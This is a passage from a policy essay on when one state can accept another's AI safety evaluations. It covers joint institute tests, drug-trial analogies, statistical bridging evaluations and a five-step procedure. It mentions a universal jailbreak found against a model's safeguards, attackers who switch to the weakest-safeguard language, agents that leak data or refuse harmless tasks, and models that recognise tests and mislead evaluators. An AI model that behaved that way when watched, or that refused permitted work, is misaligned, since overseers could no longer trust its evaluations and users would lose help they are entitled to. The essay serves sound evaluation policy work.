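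Using the same test everywhere can also spread its mistakes. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every country used the same faulty instructions, their results could agree closely and all underestimate what the model can do. Seah and colleagues recommend checking the records of failed attempts and considering excluding puzzles where the test environment repeatedly caused failures.

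### How the exercises compare with E17

The institutes broadly followed one protocol, as E17 requires, but didn't test every language with the same prompts. The full set had 699 prompts, while the Cantonese set had only 148 and the Farsi set 248, and neither included the 251 jailbreak prompts. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, so leaving out those prompts could make a model look safer. For example, if 90% of answers were acceptable in the other categories and 50% in the jailbreak category, the overall rate would be 76% with the full set and 90% without the jailbreak prompts. The institutes warned that the headline figures might exclude languages with partial translations. Excluding them avoids this error but leaves less evidence for those languages.

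The institutes didn't fully fix the endpoints in advance either. During the ten-language exercise, they refined their definitions of safety and added a "not applicable" category for answers that didn't fit. In the agent exercise, the first instructions for the automated graders listed only ways to fail. The graders flagged some successful outcomes as failures, so the institutes added ways to pass. Such changes are sensible while researchers are developing a test, but in a test that decides whether a product is acceptable, these changes would let evaluators alter the result after seeing the answers.

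The agent exercise also combined safety and competence in one endpoint. In tasks where carelessness could cause harm, an agent failed if it leaked information, refused a harmless request, or couldn't operate its tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and errors in translating the tools' code caused further failures in other languages. An agent might therefore have a low pass rate in Telugu because it was dangerous, because it was incompetent, or because a translated tool didn't work. A government would respond differently to each problem, so it would need separate rates.

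E17 also calls for planning how to judge consistency. Before the main ten-language test, Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice, and judged the results "sufficiently consistent". The published method gives no numerical margin for that judgement or for how far Japan's and Australia's results could differ from Singapore's.

The ten-language exercise had enough prompts to detect a moderate overall difference between languages, but only a large one within most types of harm. If a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of English prompts, and the answers are assumed to be independent, testing 699 prompts in each language gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 6 percentage points in another language. Within a single category of 100 prompts, the drop would have to be about 17 points to have the same chance of being detected.

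The agent exercise was less sensitive. With 156 tasks per language and a pass rate of 46% in one language, the rate in another would have to be about 15 percentage points lower for researchers to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm quantitative conclusions and emphasise patterns of behaviour instead.

Even so, chance in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all the variation between languages. One agent had a 46% pass rate. If it were equally safe in all nine languages, its highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 12 points, but they differed by about 24, from 33% to 57%. The mixed endpoint and the translation errors make it hard to say whether the rest of the variation reflects a difference in safety.

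The main fraud and leak results came from a single run of each task, and repeating the tasks would have made them more reliable. The hacking results show how much one run can mislead. On a set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 45, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A government with a limited budget might therefore do better to run each task five times and spend the rest of the money on new tasks, although the best number of runs will vary between tests.

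By E17's standards, the exercises resemble early trials that help researchers choose a dose and an endpoint. The institutes said their main goal was to improve testing methods. They did not disclose which of the two models in the ten-language exercise produced which results, and they did not name the models in the agent exercise. A government outside the network can therefore learn from the methods but can't use the published scores to decide whether a particular product is safe.

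### Who could check the results

When Kenya's institute graded answers that Singapore had generated, it accepted foreign data but made its own judgment. Its staff still had to trust that Singapore had used the right model and settings.

Adan and colleagues examined which institutes could run tests themselves. Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in the later two, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the agent exercise. The reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise.

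Kenya contributed more to the agent exercise than it had before, writing ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, all risks that mattered to Kenyans. Singapore then ran the tasks and set the framework for scoring them. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing in this way doesn't give an institute the authority to decide what to test or the means to repeat the test. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

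Their evidence comes from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other institutes. An institute with no recorded tests may still have run some. Canada's position was close to Kenya's, so national income can't fully explain the countries' positions. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

Whether an institute needs direct access depends on the model. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are open-weight models, and the institutes published the ten-language prompts, so Kenya could repeat that test if it had enough computing power and the exact settings. One model in the agent exercise had closed weights, so an institute repeating that exercise would also need access from the developer. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute had a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of dedicated computing.

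Lack of access matters most where the automated graders are weakest. In most categories of the agent exercise, the graders' disagreement with people was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could spot errors in Kiswahili but had no documented control over the graders. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, isn't a member of the network.

### Tests by pairs of governments

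The UK and the US have gone further in testing specific products together. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* describes an agreement under which their institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff. The institutes then tested two models before their release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model released on 22 October 2024, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one released on 5 December. Each report gives findings for a named product, which the network's reports do not.

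MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the work on Claude as parallel, with each institute running "separate but complementary tests", so neither institute's test replaced the other's. The two governments shared results, but that doesn't show that either treated the other's finding as sufficient for a decision. MLex reported the publication of the results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, so a third country relying on the published results would have received them too late to act before people began using the model.

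In January 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported that the two countries' institutes had jointly tested how agents handle sensitive data during routine office tasks. The two institutes found a persistent risk of leaks even when nobody was trying to cause one. Their tests extend the network's earlier work on careless agents, which involved nine institutes.

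Two institutes can test more by dividing the work, but each must then rely on the other's results. Suppose each can run 100 tests. If both run the same 100, they can check every result but cover nothing extra. If they share no tests, they cover 200, but each has to trust its partner for half of them. With 20 tests in common, they would still cover 180. If 10% of one institute's results were wrong at random and the other's were all correct, comparing results on the 20 shared tests would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one error.

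## What a state could require before accepting a foreign AI evaluation

Governments have learned a good deal from their joint tests about measuring a model together. They haven't agreed on what one government may conclude from a test that another ran, or on when it should run its own. Researchers and officials have proposed partial answers.

### Existing proposals

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office could "mutually recognise evaluation results" and agree on which of them tests which systems. Each could still set its own risk thresholds, much as drug regulators under E5 use the same data but decide separately. Recognition is only one entry in a table of ideas, and the paper leaves the details to officials.

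*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) recommends agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline. A state that signed one would be accepting another region's judgment that a system met the baseline, which takes more trust than accepting the evaluation data.

EU law already allows for something similar. According to Recital 127 in the preamble to the AI Act, the European Commission should pursue agreements with other countries on recognising the results of their assessment bodies. Article 39 allows such bodies to do the work of EU-approved assessors if they meet the act's requirements. These provisions concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The foreign body would also apply the EU's own rules, so this differs from accepting a test that another state designed for itself.

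The country index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes an indicator for mutual recognition, which a country meets if its accreditation body has signed one of two international arrangements. The arrangements cover many kinds of laboratories and certifiers, so a country can meet the indicator without ever having accepted a foreign AI evaluation.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) sets out portability as a goal, meaning that different institutions can run the same evaluation on their own equipment. Portability would help a second state rerun a test, but it doesn't settle when that state could skip the rerun. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that companies won't want to go through many rounds of testing that yield the same evidence. It argues that if national institutes agreed on the steps for one kind of evaluation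 and wrote them into their domestic rules, those steps would amount to a standard.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public testing bodies, completed its first agreed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how models tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results. Capability tests are probably least affected by the country, so the network has so far agreed on methods mainly where foreign results were already easiest to accept. It plans to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

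Governments remain cautious about going further. When the network announced an earlier consensus in February 2026, NIST (2026) called it preliminary and said the American centre would continue to advocate for US interests. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on compatible standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices. They promised to explore coordinated evaluations, but not to conduct them.

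### A five-step test

The drug guidelines E5 and E17 suggest a more specific procedure, which the five steps below adapt to AI. No government has adopted these steps as a standard.

1. Is the evidence complete by the accepting state's rules, and does it concern the exact system that people there will use?
2. Can the accepting state verify how the evaluators ran the tests?
3. How sensitive is each result to local factors?
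4. Should the state accept the result, request a bridging evaluation (a limited local test of whether the result holds there) or request a full local evaluation?
5. What must the company monitor, and which changes end the acceptance?

Suppose a company in country A wants to offer a chatbot in country B, where most people speak another language. A's institute has run three tests. It measured how well the model finds flaws in software, counted how often harmful prompts in English produced a usable answer, and simulated fraud against bank customers in A.

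### Complete evidence about the right system

B can judge completeness only if it has written down what it requires, and many states haven't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments tend to name evaluation methods without stating thresholds. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear only twice in the sample. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear in only two jurisdictions.

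The United States has had the same problem. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, but Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that it had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Until a state defines its requirements, a foreign institute can't supply complete evidence that a model meets them.

If B has written down its requirements, the company can match each test to the requirement it addresses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a portfolio of test reports in a common format, with a table linking each piece of evidence to a legal provision. B's officials could use the table to find gaps. As with drugs, the company could then fill a gap with a test conducted in any country, unless the missing evidence concerned B itself.

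The tested system must also match the one on sale. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards, one that works for many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own tests confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A foreign government relying on AISI's findings would have had good evidence about the model's hacking ability, but its evidence about the safeguards would have been out of date.

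The model's name and version aren't enough to establish a match. The network's *Best Practice* warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save computing power. It asks evaluators to record the provider, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. B should ask the company for the same details about the product it will sell in B and compare each one. In the example, the weights, instructions and filters are identical, and only the language differs.

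### Checking how the evaluators worked

The FDA can inspect a foreign hospital when it doubts a trial. An AI evaluation is easier to check in one respect, because evaluators can save every prompt and answer. The network's *Best Practice* asks them to keep these logs, along with the automated grader's decisions and the version of the test code. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should disclose how far people checked the automated scores and their relationship with the developer.

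B's officials can regrade a sample of answers if they have the logs, and rerun some prompts if they have access to the model. Suppose 20 of A's 1,000 English prompts produced harmful answers. If B reruns 200 of those 1,000 prompts, chosen at random, it should expect about four harmful answers. If both countries tested the same system, B would get ten or more less than 1% of the time, so a result that high would give B good reason to ask whether A had tested a different one.

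Logs of the reported runs won't show whether someone left out unfavourable ones. The network's *Best Practice* recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their planned experiments before they start work on the model. If A's institute also files the plan with B, B can check for omissions by comparing the tests A planned with those it reported.

Early access to models is harder to guarantee. In October 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a request that American developers not give Britain's AISI new models before release, according to a newspaper report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A smaller country can't count on early access if Britain's institute can nearly lose it.

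B may therefore have to rely on private evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outsiders assess their models. But the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company can skip this assessment if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. B could insist on minimum conditions such as those in AEF-1, an industry standard that Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* says covers independence, depth of access and transparency.

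If B can't verify a reassuring result by any of these means, it should treat the result as missing. But it should still follow up a worrying result that it can't verify, as the FDA does with warnings from badly run trials.

### Accept, bridge or repeat

B now considers each result separately, because a single foreign report can contain some findings that carry over and others that don't.

| A's test | What could differ in B | Reasonable decision |
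|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Little, if the tools and computing budget match | Accept |
| Refusing harmful prompts in English | The language of the prompts | Bridging evaluation |
| Simulated fraud against A's bank customers | Customers' habits, banks' defences and the law | Full local evaluation |

A bridging evaluation makes sense when B can name one or two local factors that might change a sound result and can test them directly. When local factors determine nearly all of the result, as with the fraud test, too little of the foreign evaluation applies in B for a bridging evaluation to build on.

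If A tested the wrong system or ran its test badly, a bridging evaluation can't fix the result, just as a bridging study can't fix a drug trial with an unacceptable control group. B can ask A's institute to run the test again properly instead of repeating all of it at home.

States could share a test and each set its own threshold for passing it, much as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends that general standards define families of tests and leave the thresholds to each sector. For example, B might accept A's method of counting harmful answers but tolerate fewer of them.

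### A bridging evaluation in numbers

In A, 2% of 1,000 harmful prompts in English produced a harmful answer. Before testing in its own language, B decides that it could accept a rate up to 3.5 percentage points higher. It will conclude that A's result carries over only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below that margin. The standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

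where *p* is the share of harmful answers and *n* the number of prompts in each country. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

| Prompts in B's language | Harmful answers | Difference from A | 95% interval | Below 3.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 (4%) | 2 points | 0.1 to 3.9 | No |
| 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes |

The measured rates are the same in both rows. With 500 prompts, B can't rule out a difference larger than it would accept, but with 2,000 it can. Both intervals lie above zero, so the safeguards are almost certainly weaker in B's language. The larger test passes anyway, because B decided beforehand that a gap of this size was tolerable.

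B should also choose the number of prompts in advance. Given A's result, a model with a true rate of 4% in B would pass a 500-prompt test about 38% of the time and a 2,000-prompt test about 74% of the time. If its true rate were 2%, as in A, it would nearly always pass with 500. If a company that failed with 500 were allowed to keep adding prompts until it passed, an unsafe model would be more likely to pass by luck. B should either set the rule for enlarging the test beforehand or start again with new prompts.

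The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose B's team wrote only 100 different requests, each in 20 versions. If answers to versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 prompts carry about as much information as 690 independent ones. The upper limit rises to 3.7 points, and the model fails.

B doesn't need A's result to judge the prompts that B tested itself. If B can tolerate a rate of 5.5%, which is A's 2% plus the margin, it can compare its own result with that ceiling. With 2,000 prompts, the upper limit on the local rate is about 4.9%, so the model would pass. The foreign evaluation is useful for everything B didn't test, such as other kinds of harm and slower, more expert attacks. B could infer little about weapons from a bridging evaluation of insults and pirated films, so it should spread its prompts across the categories in A's evaluation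 and include those where language is most likely to matter.

### Failures too rare to count

Some answers, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, would be unacceptable even once. If B finds none in its 2,000 prompts, the upper 95% bound on their rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a million requests of the same kind from people in B would still produce 1,500 such answers. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, B would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

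B could add A's 1,000 prompts, which also produced no such answer, and claim a bound of 0.1% only by assuming that these rare failures are equally common in both languages. It has little reason to assume that, because it has just found that ordinary failures are about twice as common in its own language.

A grader that misses harmful answers raises the bound further. If it catches only half of them, as the automated grader did for one model in Japanese, the bound doubles to 0.3%. Native speakers could check all 2,000 answers instead, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each.

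### When acceptance should end

B needs to decide in advance which changes to an AI product would end its acceptance of the evaluation, because a company can change the product overnight, while an approved drug remains the same substance.

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must update its safety report on a model if further training, new tools or more computing have materially changed what the model can do. Other grounds include a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and new evidence that the earlier evaluations don't apply outside the test. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

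B could adopt these triggers and add local ones, such as a new filter for its language. It wouldn't have to repeat the whole evaluation each time. If an update doubled the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 8%, a fresh set of 500 prompts would have more than a 90% chance of showing a statistically significant rise. A company could run such a check before every release and send B the logs.

Monitoring has to cover the failures that no test was large enough to find. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. But companies send these reports to EU authorities. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators, as *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*,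 in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out. B should require direct notice of incidents as a condition of acceptance, since it might otherwise learn about them from the news.

### One protocol for several states

If several states want evidence about the same model, they could plan one evaluation together, much as companies plan one trial for several regions under E17. Their institutes would agree in advance on the model version, the filters, the definition of a harmful answer and the margin for each language. Each institute would then run the prompts in its own language, and all would run a common set in English. If two institutes got different results on the common set, they would know that the difference came from their laboratories and could fix it before comparing languages.

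The institutes have done parts of this in their joint exercises, but they changed definitions along the way and set no numerical margin. They would have to settle the definitions and the margin beforehand for a government to act on the results.

Such an evaluation could avoid one of E17's major compromises, which is that the main result averages over all regions. An average across languages is of little use to B, whose people mostly use one of them. Prompts are inexpensive enough for every institute to have 2,000, so each state could get its own result. Testing many languages would still produce false alarms, so the protocol should provide for a second test before anyone draws conclusions.

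The larger benefit is speed. If A takes six weeks to test a model, then B takes four weeks and C another four, C finishes in week 14. A company that releases a new version every three months would have replaced the model by then. If all three start together, they finish in week six, and the company arranges access only once.

Every institute should keep some of its test prompts secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an executive at Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests, argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely shared ones. His company would profit from that, but ISED makes the same point and recommends that evaluators hold back a large part of their test sets.

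It's uncertain whether enough governments would take part. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and neither have Google and Meta. The signatories could begin with models from the companies that signed, though the US government's earlier request to keep new models from AISI shows that a developer's consent may not be enough. For a country that joins late or wasn't invited, a bridging evaluation is still the more realistic option.

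### Attackers, updates and unproven measures

Some weaknesses in the drug analogy limit what any of the five steps can achieve. People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works, whereas patients don't search for a dose that will harm them. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. At 4%, the chance is 98%, so the difference between 2% and 4% that the bridging evaluation measured hardly matters to such a person.

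B can deal with this by measuring both the rate over a sample of prompts and the time that skilled testers need to find a jailbreak. The rate describes what happens when people make ordinary requests, and the time gives some indication of how well the safeguards resist determined attackers. The second measure is rough, since another team might have needed two hours or twenty to do what AISI did in six. Testers also shouldn't limit it to the local language, because an attacker can write in whichever language has the weakest safeguards. This gives A a reason to study B's results too.

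The pace of change is a more manageable problem. A new version of a model can make last month's result obsolete, but an automated test takes far less time to repeat than a drug trial. States could agree to accept a testing procedure and have the company repeat it for every version. The institutes would still have to write a harder test once models score near the maximum, because the old test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

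Interpreting a score is much harder. Drug trials can count deaths, but nobody has shown how many more crimes follow when a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 4%. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which evaluators obtained them. Newer tests have the same limitation. The best models correctly answered about 67% of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, according to FedScoop, but that figure doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon.

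In drug terms, nearly every AI safety score is a surrogate endpoint that nobody has validated. A bridging evaluation can show that a score is similar in two countries, but a score that is a poor guide to harm in one will be a poor guide in the other. This is the most serious objection, and more local testing won't answer it. States could pay for studies of what people manage to do with a model's help. Until they have the results, they should accept foreign scores as measurements, not as proof of safety.

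### Secrecy and harm from abroad

Drug companies sometimes hide bad results, and AI developers may too. With AI, the home government may also want to hide them. A state that finds that a domestic model is very good at breaking into foreign networks has a reason not to tell other countries. Preregistration and reruns would expose some omissions, but no procedure will uncover a test that B doesn't know about. B should therefore treat a foreign report as evidence only about the risks it covers.

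Models that recognise a test can also mislead evaluators (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). B would learn more from records of real use than from running another similar test.

A drug that B refuses to approve won't harm many patients in B, but someone in another country can use a model that B has banned to attack B's hospitals. B therefore has to decide whether to allow the product at home, using the five steps, and also how to defend itself against models it can't keep out. For the second decision, A's findings about hacking ability are useful even if the company never sells anything in B. B would want those findings before the model's release in A.

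### Cheap tests, trade and dangerous knowledge

ICH wrote E5 largely to avoid slow and expensive repeat trials. That reason is much weaker for a test that consists of 2,000 prompts. If B can rerun A's evaluation in an afternoon, it might as well, and it should be more willing than a drug regulator to ask for local evidence.

This reply works only for the cheap tests. An evaluation that depends on virologists or experienced hackers can't be repeated in an afternoon, and few governments can afford many of them. Delo puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's institute at almost $90 million. Most countries have much less, so they would do best to rerun the automated tests themselves and rely on foreign institutes for the expensive ones.

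Even cheap tests can add up to a trade barrier. If 50 countries each demanded a different local evaluation, a large American company could cope, but a small developer might sell in only five of them. The European Commission's recital links recognising foreign assessments to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. A state can show that its demand is about safety by naming the local factor that worries it, publishing the result that would satisfy it, and holding domestic developers to the same test. But a government eager for investment might also recognise a weak foreign evaluation, so an agreement on recognition should leave each state free to ask for a bridging evaluation when it can justify the request in this way.

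Sharing the evidence from some tests is risky. ICH can expect companies to hand over full trial reports because a blood-pressure study, for example, doesn't contain information that helps people cause harm. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain the correct answers, which could help someone make one. ISED recommends keeping such material from the public and sharing it only with vetted recipients, such as the network's members. Everyone else would get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with artificial examples. Even then, if each of ten institutes independently had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%.

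B could reduce the risk by sending an official to read the logs at A's institute or sending its own questions for A to run. If A refuses both, B can't complete the second step of the test and would have to accept A's verdict or do without the evidence. Most countries are likely to face that choice for weapons tests.
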